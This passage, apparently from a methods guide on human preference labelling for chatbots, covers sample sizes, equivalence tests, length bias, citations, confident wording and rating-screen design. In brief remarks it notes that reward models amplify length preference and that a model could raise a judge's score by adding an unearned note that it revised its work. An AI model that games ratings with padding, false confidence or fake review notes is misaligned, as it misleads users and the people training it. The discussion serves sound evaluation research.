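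A study needs more verdicts when the same people vote repeatedly. If each rater gives m verdicts and the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater is ρ, the required total grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 verdicts per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a study that would need 400 independent verdicts needs 780, from 39 raters. Repeated votes on the same answers raise the number further. Recruiting more raters and using more answers is usually better than collecting more votes from the same few.

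The test against rivals needs more verdicts because it compares two win rates, each with its own uncertainty. Distinguishing a 57 percent win rate from 50 percent takes about 800 independent verdicts on each version, or 1,600 altogether. A project with a small budget could begin with the side-by-side test, where the effect is likely to be easiest to see, and run the larger test only if the first shows an effect.

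### Showing that an effect is negligible

Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found no indication that marking essays on a screen instead of on paper affected the scores. Such a result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. *Judging the Judges*, which tested ways to reduce bias in LLM judges, makes the same distinction. With 400 comparisons, its tests could reliably detect only improvements of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more, so the paper treats smaller differences as unresolved.

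An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter. Before collecting votes, researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they are willing to ignore. Suppose they treat any vote share between 45 and 55 percent as close enough to even. After collecting the votes, they run two tests, one against a true share of 45 percent or lower and the other against a true share of 55 percent or higher. If they can reject both at the 5 percent level, they conclude that the share is within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between 45 and 55 percent.

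The table applies this rule to four results, treating the verdicts as independent. "Different from 50%" means significantly different in an ordinary test at the 5 percent level.

| Result | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% of 60 verdicts | 46–67% | No | No |
| 57% of 1,000 verdicts | 54–60% | Yes | No |
| 51% of 1,000 verdicts | 48–54% | No | Yes |
| 52% of 5,000 verdicts | 51–53% | Yes | Yes |

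The 60 verdicts in *Judging the Judges* don't establish a preference for Markdown, but they don't rule out a large one either. The last row shows a real preference that is too small to matter for the project.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If the true share is exactly 50 percent, a project needs about 860 independent verdicts for an 80 percent chance of showing that the share is within 5 percentage points of 50, and about 2,400 to show that it is within 3. The margin should depend on how the project will use the labels. On an arena's rating scale, winning 55 percent of the time corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. A format effect of that size may be harmless when two chatbots are 200 points apart, but it could reverse their order when they are 20 points apart.

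Equivalence on average also does not mean that every rater is indifferent. Results from the raters with opposite tastes in the earlier example would easily pass the test, so the project still needs to measure how much the effect varies between raters.

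## Measuring and handling answer length

A project can remove bold type from an answer without changing the words, but shortening the answer means cutting some of them. Raters who prefer a longer answer may therefore prefer it for what the extra words say rather than for its length. Three possible answers to "How do I reheat leftover rice?" show the difference.

| Answer | Words | Text |
|---|---|---|
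| Short | 20 | Add a splash of water, cover the rice, and microwave it until it is steaming hot all the way through. |
| Complete | 40 | The short answer, then: Throw it away if it stood out overnight, because reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria may have left. |
| Padded | 40 | The short answer, then: Leftover rice is a handy ingredient, and with a little care it can taste almost as good as fresh rice. |

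A rater has good reason to prefer the complete answer to the short one, since the extra sentence could prevent food poisoning. Choosing the padded answer over the short one because it looks more thorough would be presentation bias under almost any definition of quality. Word count alone cannot distinguish the complete answer from the padded one.

Longer answers are not always preferred. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as a judge and found that answers repeating the same text three times lost to the single copy more often than they won. Answers that a model had been told to fill with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won, while detailed answers beat ordinary ones. They concluded that length influences the judge mainly through the amount of information in an answer. However, their entropy-based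 measure of information also rises with word count, so it only roughly separates information from length.

Shortening answers can also remove facts the user needs. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers told five models that the user liked short answers, then checked which facts survived. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84. The share of critical items it kept, the ones a user needed for the decision at hand, fell from 88 to 70 percent, and the share of optional items fell from 45 to 23 percent. GPT-6 Luna wrote only 162 words to begin with. Its answers shrank to 108 words, and its share of critical items fell from 97 to 94 percent. A project whose labels reward brevity risks training a model to leave out facts that users need.

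### Longer explanations and confidence

People trust an answer more when its explanation is longer, even if the explanation does not help them tell whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 179 people and three language models. Each model first chose an answer to a question, then wrote explanations for it in several styles, so the length of the explanation had no effect on whether the answer was correct.

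The researchers used three answer lengths. For long explanations, they gave the model no instruction about length, and the medians ranged from 64 to 115 words depending on the model. For short ones, they asked for as few words as possible and got medians of 24 to 34. The third version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers combined each length with three levels of stated certainty, for a total of nine styles.

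Each participant saw 40 questions, each in one style, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions so hard that people without training do little better than chance, and another group saw trivia questions. The models answered between 50 and 63 percent of the questions correctly.

Confidence rose with each step in length. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, but not how large the difference is. The Bayes factor was more than 100 for short explanations compared with the bare statement, and 25 for long explanations compared with short ones.

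The extra text made people more confident, but it did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated the probability that a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 if people were guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means that the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this probability as if it had one.

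The long explanations gave reasons, unlike the padding in the remark about fresh rice, but a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. In this experiment, a long explanation was not a reliable sign that the model knew the answer, though it's reasonable to suppose that someone who can explain an answer probably knows it. Participants also had little knowledge of their own to judge the answers by. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

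The participants estimated correctness instead of choosing between two answers, so the experiment does not measure how much length shifts preference labels. But a rater who can't check a claim and is told to put accuracy first has to rely on much the same impression of correctness.

### From summaries to reward models

Researchers were already concerned about the effect of length in early work on training language models from human preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and it learned to write longer summaries than the people who had written the posts. After the researchers adjusted for length, labelers preferred the model's summaries about 65 percent of the time, down about 5 percentage points.

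Length mattered more on news articles. As summaries, labelers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the news site's own highlights 5.54. The three sentences were also longer, averaging 475 characters to the highlights' 314. A regression predicted that at equal length the three sentences would score 5.68, which removes about four fifths of their lead. But the researchers also read the 20 comparisons in which labelers had most strongly preferred the three sentences, and in 13 of them the highlights had left out a key point. So part of the apparent effect of length was probably due to the three sentences being more complete.

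In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human-labeled answers to open questions. Reinforcement learning with this model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers then grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. These gains accounted for only 2 percent of the total improvement in reward, and the rest came from moving to longer answers. Gains within bands accounted for 53 percent on a dataset labeled by upvotes and 27 percent on one labeled by an automatic procedure.

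Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and scored each answer on its length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

On the open questions, the model trained for length beat its untrained version in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for the model trained with the real reward model. LLM judges made these comparisons, and their bias toward longer answers may have contributed to the wins. That bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight untrained answers produced longer text but won only 48 percent of comparisons. Training for length also changed the answers in other ways.

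Human raters preferred the longer answer in 55.7 percent of pairs. The reward model amplified this slight preference, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72.

Raters still favor longer answers in more recent data. In the votes behind *Worth the Wait?*, an answer with twice as much text as its rival won about 10 percentage points more often, and length also had a positive coefficient in the Compar:IA votes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings than other features did. Some of this preference is a sincere wish for detail, since 24 percent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7 percent asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often also gave length less weight.

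People may prefer answers that do not serve them well. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than losing ones, and that higher preference scores were associated with lower safety ratings. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed less understanding after longer replies and more after concrete elaboration. That study was observational, and the tutor may simply have given longer replies to confused students.

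Reward models no longer all favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One, DeBERTa, chose the right solution 84 percent of the time when it was verbose and 50 percent when it was concise. The other four did better when the right solution was concise. One of these chose it 81 percent of the time when it was concise and 56 percent when it was verbose. Adding a length penalty in training, a common remedy for bias toward long answers, could make models like these four worse.

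### People and LLM judges

Judges also differ in how often they prefer the longer answer. *Judging the Judges* includes 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table shows, for each judge, the number of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the number in which it chose the shorter.

| Judge | Net choices of the longer answer, out of 50 pairs |
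|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 |
| GPT-4o | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 |

Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could easily be chance. In 25 other pairs, one answer was a cut-off version of the other. All five judges chose the whole answer at least 88 percent of the time, so they could detect missing content. They disagreed over extra words. The study's human annotators compared only Markdown with prose, so there are no human results on length to compare with these.

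Two other studies compared LLM judges with people directly. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test cases. In 248 of these (59 percent), it chose the longer answer while people preferred the shorter one. If length had played no part, the figure should have been near half. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software, found a weaker pattern. LLM judges gave lower scores than people did, and the gap was slightly smaller for longer answers, but length explained only about 3 percent of the variation in the gap. The two sets of scores agreed closely for short, medium and long answers.

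On this evidence, some LLM judges favor length a little more than people do, and a project can't assume whether its own judge does. A reasonable first test would be to show both the judge and a group of raters fifty padded pairs and fifty truncated pairs from the project's own prompts.

### Matching pairs by length

The simplest remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. A project might keep a pair if

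|length A − length B| / (the greater length) ≤ 0.1.

A study can discard pairs of answers that fail a length check or ask the models to write to a fixed length. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, did the latter with summaries of 200 news articles, setting the target at 10 percent of each article's length. A program counted the words in each draft, told the model how far off it was, and asked for another until a draft came within 10 percent of the target. This repetition was needed because only 7 to 60 percent of first drafts, depending on the model, were close enough.

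After this treatment, the longer summary won 57 percent of the comparisons that LLM judges decided, down from 74 percent. The average length gap between the winning and losing summaries fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. Zarei and colleagues measured how consistently the judges behaved, not whether they agreed with people.

Singhal and colleagues tried a gentler version on training labels. For every pair in which the preferred answer was, say, 20 tokens longer, they kept one in which it was 20 tokens shorter. On the human-labeled questions, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. Balancing discards data, which may explain some of the loss. The discarded data includes pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better.

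Matching lengths assumes that the question can be answered equally well at the chosen length. This is true by definition for a news summary that must fit a fixed slot on a page. With a 20-word limit, the complete answer to the rice question would lose its warning or some of its instructions.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. To correct for length, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each instruction, it is

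P(chatbot wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s)).

Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. φ is the chatbot's length coefficient, and θ is its advantage after accounting for length. After fitting the regression, the researchers set Δ to zero and calculate the predicted win rate.

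"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" reports how a correction for answer length affects GPT-4's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark. When GPT-4 was prompted to be as detailed as possible instead of as concise as possible, its raw win rate rose from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but its length-controlled rate rose only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, though Chatbot Arena's voters also prefer longer answers.

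Someone can abuse the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression then attributes those answers' losses to their short length and predicts that the model would do well at full length. In one test, this trick raised a win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of φ in the fit reduced it to 12.2 percent.

Dubois and colleagues state that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare answers as if they had the same length. It also assumes that the regression has learned the effect of length correctly, an assumption that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) warned about for a similar adjustment. Like style control, the method can underrate a chatbot whose longer answers contain more useful facts.

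### Comparison within length bands

Hu and colleagues proposed an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which changes the reference answer instead of the score. GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. A chatbot's 450-word answer is then compared with the reference of 400 to 600 words, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the chatbot wins.

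The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under three different instructions. The usual reference is AlpacaEval's, which averages 363 words.

| Instruction | People, usual reference | GPT-4 judge, usual reference | Length-controlled | People, same band | GPT-4 judge, same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
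| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With the usual reference, asking for detail instead of concision raised the win rate by 51 points among human raters and 50 points with the GPT-4 judge, so people rewarded detail about as strongly as the judge did. Comparing answers only within the same length band reduced the difference among human raters to 26 points. Those remaining points may reflect better answers or differences in length within a band, since an answer of 210 words can still be compared with one of 390.

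Hu and colleagues treat the difference between the length-controlled rates and the human votes as a fault in length control. That seems too harsh, because the human votes include a preference for length, which the correction tries to remove.

Using length bands assumes that a good reference answer exists at every length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or cutting an answer to fit a band may make it worse. A weak, padded reference makes any long answer compared with it look better. If the reference is strong, a complete answer gets no credit for saying more than a shorter answer would have, because the reference is about as long.

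### Telling raters how to treat padding

Researchers can also instruct raters on how to account for length. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, asked labelers to imagine that each summary had a length limit equal to its actual length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labelers judged which used its own limit better. The researchers found that length then had no significant effect on quality judgments. Many of the labelers had also worked on the Reddit summaries, but the task had changed along with the instruction, so the instruction may not fully explain the result.

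Treating length as a budget suits summaries, which are meant to save space, but applied literally it penalizes complete answers. The short rice answer gives three useful pieces of advice in 20 words (add water, cover, heat through), and the complete one gives four in 40. The short answer therefore scores higher, with 0.15 pieces of advice per word against 0.10.

For most chatbot questions, a better instruction would tell raters to credit any extra fact the user would want, penalize sentences that add nothing, and otherwise ignore length. This assumes that raters can recognize filler. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could not tell which explanations deserved their confidence, so on specialist topics the instruction will work only with raters who know the subject.

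### The rice answers under each remedy

Suppose that, with no remedy, raters choose the complete answer over the short one 70 percent of the time and the padded answer over the short one 60 percent of the time.

| Remedy | Complete against short | Padded against short |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins 70% | Wins 60% |
| Keep pairs within 10% in length | Pair discarded | Pair discarded |
| Length-controlled win rate | Wins 56% | Wins 45% |
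| 200-word bands | Wins 70% | Wins 60% |
| Budget instruction, read as advice per word | Loses | Loses |
| Credit useful facts, penalize filler | Wins | Loses |

The length-controlled figures are for two hypothetical chatbots, one that habitually writes like the complete answer and one that pads. Both have φ = 0.8 and a typical length gap of one standard deviation, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The first chatbot's win rate of 70 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and subtracting 0.61 leaves 0.24, or 56 percent. The same subtraction lowers the padding chatbot's log-odds from 0.41 to −0.20, and its win rate from 60 to 45 percent. The adjustment therefore penalizes length from useful warnings as much as length from empty remarks.

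The 200-word bands make no difference here because 20-word and 40-word answers fall into the same band. Narrower bands would compare both long answers, the complete one and the padded one, with a 40-word reference. If that reference included the warning, the complete answer would roughly tie with it and the padded answer should lose. If the reference was padded, the complete answer should win and the padded answer would tie.

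Only the final instruction rewards the warning and penalizes the filler, because it has someone read the extra sentence. A project that can't do this for every label can do it for a sample. Raters would mark whether the longer answer contains anything useful that the shorter one lacks, and the project would compare how often longer answers win with and without such an addition. If longer answers win just as often without a useful addition, raters are rewarding length itself. If they win only when they add something useful, correcting for length would mostly remove deserved credit.

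## Citations, confident wording and source labels

Raters often can't tell whether an answer is true, so they look for reliability cues, which are features that make it seem trustworthy. One is a long explanation, which people trust more than they should. Citations, a confident tone and a note that experts have reviewed the answer may have the same effect.

A cue carries real information if answers that have it are correct more often than answers that lack it:

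P(correct | cue) > P(correct | no cue).

Raters who can't check the facts are right to give citations, confident wording and source labels some weight when these cues tend to accompany accurate answers. Otherwise, ratings that reward the cues train a reward model to score answers higher for their appearance.

A citation gives the reader good reason to believe a sentence only if the linked page supports it. For example, an answer might say "Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood [1]", about a common cholesterol drug. The link could lead to a pharmacology page that documents the interaction or to a page about growing grapefruit. A rater who doesn't open it can't tell which.

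### Citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. They had 303 online participants type ten questions each, and ChatGPT answered each question in no more than three sentences. The website showed the answer with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a numeral that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random citations taken from other people's questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

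Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. One citation raised trust, but five did not raise it significantly further. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some participants noticed that the citations were random.

Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10 percent, and trusted those answers less than the ones they didn't check. This is only a correlation, because participants chose when to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look. Looking may also have lowered their trust when the link's address belonged to an unrelated site. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations were checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that chance could explain. This is consistent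 with a random citation no longer raising trust once someone looks at it, but participants checked too few answers to be sure.

Even the valid citations were weaker evidence than they appeared, because the website searched for them after ChatGPT had written its answer. Readers could use them to check a claim but not to find out where it had come from.

Higher trust in an answer does not necessarily lead to more votes for it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks on an arena for chatbots that search the web before answering. They added citation counts to the Bradley-Terry model, the way style control adds length and format. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length. The citation coefficient means about 23 percent higher odds of winning for each unit of the normalized difference.

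Miroyan and colleagues also examined what the citations supported, since more citations could mean better research. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the web page cited for it, and classified the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The number of irrelevant citations was associated with winning almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

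Some of the "irrelevant" citations were more useful than the grapefruit-growing page. When the researchers inspected them, they found sources on related topics, claims that went slightly beyond the source, and connections the chatbot had made up. A voter might reasonably value a source on a related topic. Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes, though there may have been too few to measure one. The analysis is correlational, and Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

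The kind of source also mattered a little. After accounting for the number of citations, answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (a coefficient of −0.071, or 7 percent lower odds). This would be odd if voters were judging prestige. After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for news. If so, the label was a useful clue to how well the source fitted the question.

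### Experts who preferred fewer citations

Raters who know a field and can open the sources may behave differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 votes from SciArena, in which 102 researchers compared answers about scientific literature. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

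−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. The table shows the two measures for four short answers citing sources A to D.

| Citations in the answer | Number | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 4 | 0 |
| A, A, A, B | 4 | 0.81 |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 2 |
| A, A, B, B, C, C, D, D | 8 | 2 |

The researchers tended to vote for answers with more diversity and for answers with fewer citations. An answer one standard deviation higher on diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while an answer one standard deviation higher on number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. These figures adjust for the answers' length and amount of unique content.

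A second set of 169 comparisons, by 31 annotators who had or were working toward doctorates, showed the same pattern with larger effects (11.7 points more for diversity and 6.5 points less for number). These answers had numbered citations and a reference list that did not always match, and raters penalized mismatches by about 10 points per standard deviation. Anyone can see that a number has no entry in the list without opening a source, and the mismatch is informative because a chatbot that makes this error may also have invented references.

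The preference for fewer citations seems to contradict Search Arena, but the two analyses measure different things. Miroyan and colleagues' count rises when an answer draws on more sources. Hou and colleagues control for source diversity, so a higher count in their model mostly means citing the same sources again, as in the last row of the table compared with the one above it. Voters could like additional sources and dislike repetition, which would explain both results. The raters also differed, because Hou and colleagues used specialists reading prose full of author names and years, which gets harder to read as citations pile up. We can't tell from the data how much each difference contributes.

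Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four LLM judges, which had no access to the sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four favored diverse citations 5.2 to 7.5 points more strongly than the researchers had. None clearly penalized mismatched references in the smaller set.

The judges did respond to errors in the reference lists, however. When Hou and colleagues scrambled the words in the cited titles or changed the publication years, every judge became less likely to choose the altered answer, by 6 to 20 points. Wrong years in the past lowered preference more than years in the future, although a future year is the more obvious mistake. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points. A judge that can't open links has little way of detecting this error, which is the one most likely to mislead a reader who relies on the link.

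### Confident and complex wording

Tone is harder to test than citations because rewriting an answer to sound more certain often changes its meaning. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors and a third rated the tone. Since the instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

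The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model had refused to help.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did in every style, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. They flagged factual errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive answers and at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious ones. A project relying on the crowdworkers would conclude that the assertive answers were the most accurate, even though the researchers found nearly twice the error rate in them as in the cautious answers.

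The researchers' figures are rough because each of the five styles had about 60 answers. The true error rate for assertive answers could be anywhere from about 13 to 36 percent. It may not be higher than the rate for cautious answers, which also tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the table contains no evidence that answers with a confident tone were more accurate.

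Complex, technical wording did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers flagged factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones, so such wording may have been a weak sign of accuracy here. Complex and assertive wording both made answers seem less repetitive than they were.

Raters also tended to give assertive answers higher quality ratings. The correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.53 between complexity and quality, although better answers may simply sound more assertive. Cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings. This was partly fair, because the instruction told the model to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic, and it raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent. One model, Llama 2, had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback,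 and raters found it more assertive than other models of equal quality. The researchers consider this only preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness faster than quality, because the models differed in other ways too.

### Admitting uncertainty

If confident wording hides errors, expressing doubt might help people notice them. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were correct. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Participants could look things up elsewhere before answering.

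People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An unplanned follow-up analysis by Kim and colleagues suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

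The researchers in this experiment attached hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge did not indicate whether a particular answer was right. Participants could still benefit from the hedges because the system was so unreliable. For example, if someone's own research gives the right answer 65 percent of the time, a hedge that makes them do that research instead of accepting an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would raise their chance of being correct by 15 percentage points. With a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the same hedge would lower it by 25 points.

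A hedge is more useful if the model uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the doubt or confidence that language models put into words was often a poor match for their accuracy. They also cite experiments that highlighted the uncertain parts of generated code and of search answers, with encouraging results, particularly where the uncertainty estimates were accurate. Highlighting can direct a rater to a single doubtful figure in a long answer, which a hedge at the top can't do.

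Neither this experiment nor the one on tone asked people to choose between two otherwise identical answers. A rater may well become more careful after reading "I'm not sure" and then vote for the other answer because it sounds more competent. If enough raters do this, the labels will train the model to stop admitting doubt, even when it is justified.

### Notes about authors, reviewers and revision

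Some cues don't change the answer itself, such as a note that "92% of reviewers found this helpful." For *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes like this to answers to 4,500 benchmark questions and asked seven LLM judges to score the results from 1 to 10. Some notes named GPT-4 or the much older GPT-2 as the author. Others reported reviewers' opinions, described how carefully someone had revised the answer, or attributed it to a member of an admired or disliked group.

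These are the average changes in the scores given by one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, whose average without any note was 5.84.

| Subject of the note | Favorable note | Unfavorable note |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |

All the unfavorable notes lowered scores, and bad reviews lowered them by more than a point and a half. Of the favorable notes, only the claim of careful revision clearly raised scores, while praise from reviewers lowered them. Xu and colleagues also had a model insert plausible academic citations, which changed this judge's scores by an average of only 0.02 points.

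The average drop across all the study's unfavorable changes, including rewrites as well as notes, ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favorable changes produced much smaller average gains, between 0.02 and 0.24 points, even excluding the two types of note that had backfired.

If an interface reported the verdict of real reviewers in such a note, a rater who did not know the subject would be right to consider it. But when the note is part of the answer, a model can add it even if no one has reviewed the answer. A model trained on scores from the judge in the table could gain about three quarters of a point by adding a note that it had revised its work.

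Xu and colleagues' human evaluation covered only answers that a model had reworded to change the length or tone slightly, and it confirmed that the rewording didn't affect quality ratings. The Llama judge also barely reacted to the changes in tone, with average shifts of +0.17 and −0.07, but it took off 0.60 points for the unfavorable change in length. It therefore seems to have been more easily swayed by length than people were. Its scores moved most in response to notes about reviewers and authors, but there are no human ratings of answers with those notes for comparison.

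Human ratings stayed steady in Xu and colleagues' study, but in the other experiment an assertive tone led crowdworkers to miss errors. Two differences may explain this. The cue was stronger in that experiment, because its models were told to be authoritative and persuasive throughout, whereas Xu and colleagues' favorable rewrites added only a few scholarly terms. The question was also different, and a rater can give two versions the same mark for quality yet be less likely to look for a mistake in the more confident one.

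The effect may also depend on whether the rater is a person or an LLM. A person might dismiss "92% of reviewers found this helpful" as advertising, while an LLM judge processes it as part of the material to be scored. However, additions that leave the text unchanged can also influence people, as the numerals in Ding and colleagues' experiment did when they raised trust.

A project could separate these explanations by showing people and an LLM judge the same answers with and without a note. Half of the people would give a quality score and the other half would estimate the probability that the answer is correct, with the LLM's judgments split the same way. If the note hardly changed the people's scores, an equivalence test could show whether the effect was small enough to ignore.

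### Handling citations in the interface

Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clear criteria for citations and tools that show the relevant passage from each source. In Ding and colleagues' study, participants who hovered over a citation saw only a web address, and would have had to open the page and search it to learn whether it supported the answer. If the passage were displayed, raters could quickly see when, for example, a claim about grapefruit cited an irrelevant gardening page.

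Answers in Search Arena had around six citations each, so checking every citation in a pair of answers would take about 12 minutes per label, at a minute per citation. A project could instead have the software pick two cited claims at random from each answer and ask the rater whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. Random selection matters because raters left to choose would probably pick the claims that are easiest to check.

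The project should record those checks separately from the overall preference, so that it can see how often raters preferred an answer whose citations had failed. Asking a separate question is not enough by itself, though. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers had been asked about factual errors separately and told to use Wikipedia or Google. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests using trained annotators with an incentive to be careful.

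The order of the questions also affects the result. In the same paper, overall quality ratings tracked specific errors more closely among people who had marked those errors first. Researchers who want errors to count should therefore ask about them before asking for an overall rating. Getting an unprompted overall impression requires different people for the two tasks.

If raters aren't judging sources, a project can hide them. The software should remove the citation markers and reference list from both answers, and someone should check that the remaining text still makes sense. Hiding sources would be a mistake when evaluating a research assistant or a medical chatbot whose users need to verify what they read, because raters can't reward good sourcing they can't see.

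Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary text arena, and turned off inline citations to avoid biasing the votes. The search version won 26 percent of the 544 comparisons and lost 28 percent, and the rest were ties. On requests to look up a fact, it won significantly more often than it lost, an advantage that cannot have come from visible citations. No matching group of voters saw the citations, so the experiment does not show how many votes visible citations would have changed.

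## Setting up the rater's screen

The designer of a rating screen decides whether to show citations, how to display Markdown, formulas and code, how wide to make the columns, which answer goes on which side, whether text appears gradually, and what the rater can click. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the technical report behind a public leaderboard, describes several of these choices and the problems that two of them caused.

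### Votes inside a conversation

Scale AI runs a chat application where people talk to whichever model they choose. Occasionally it asks a user to compare two answers to their latest message. The user can decline only before seeing the answers, so nobody can skip a pair because both look bad. One answer comes from the user's current model and the other from a randomly selected opponent, with a preference for pairs that have few votes. The two answers appear side by side, without model names, as they are being written. The user picks "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad", learns which models wrote the answers, and continues the conversation from the winning answer.

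These votes come from ordinary use, and about 60 percent of participants voted three times or fewer. But the current model may have an advantage, since the user chose it and its earlier replies shaped the conversation. Scale AI therefore adds a term for the current model to the Bradley-Terry model, along with a constant that accounts for any general advantage of one side of the screen. It also applies style control for differences in tokens, Markdown elements and loading time.

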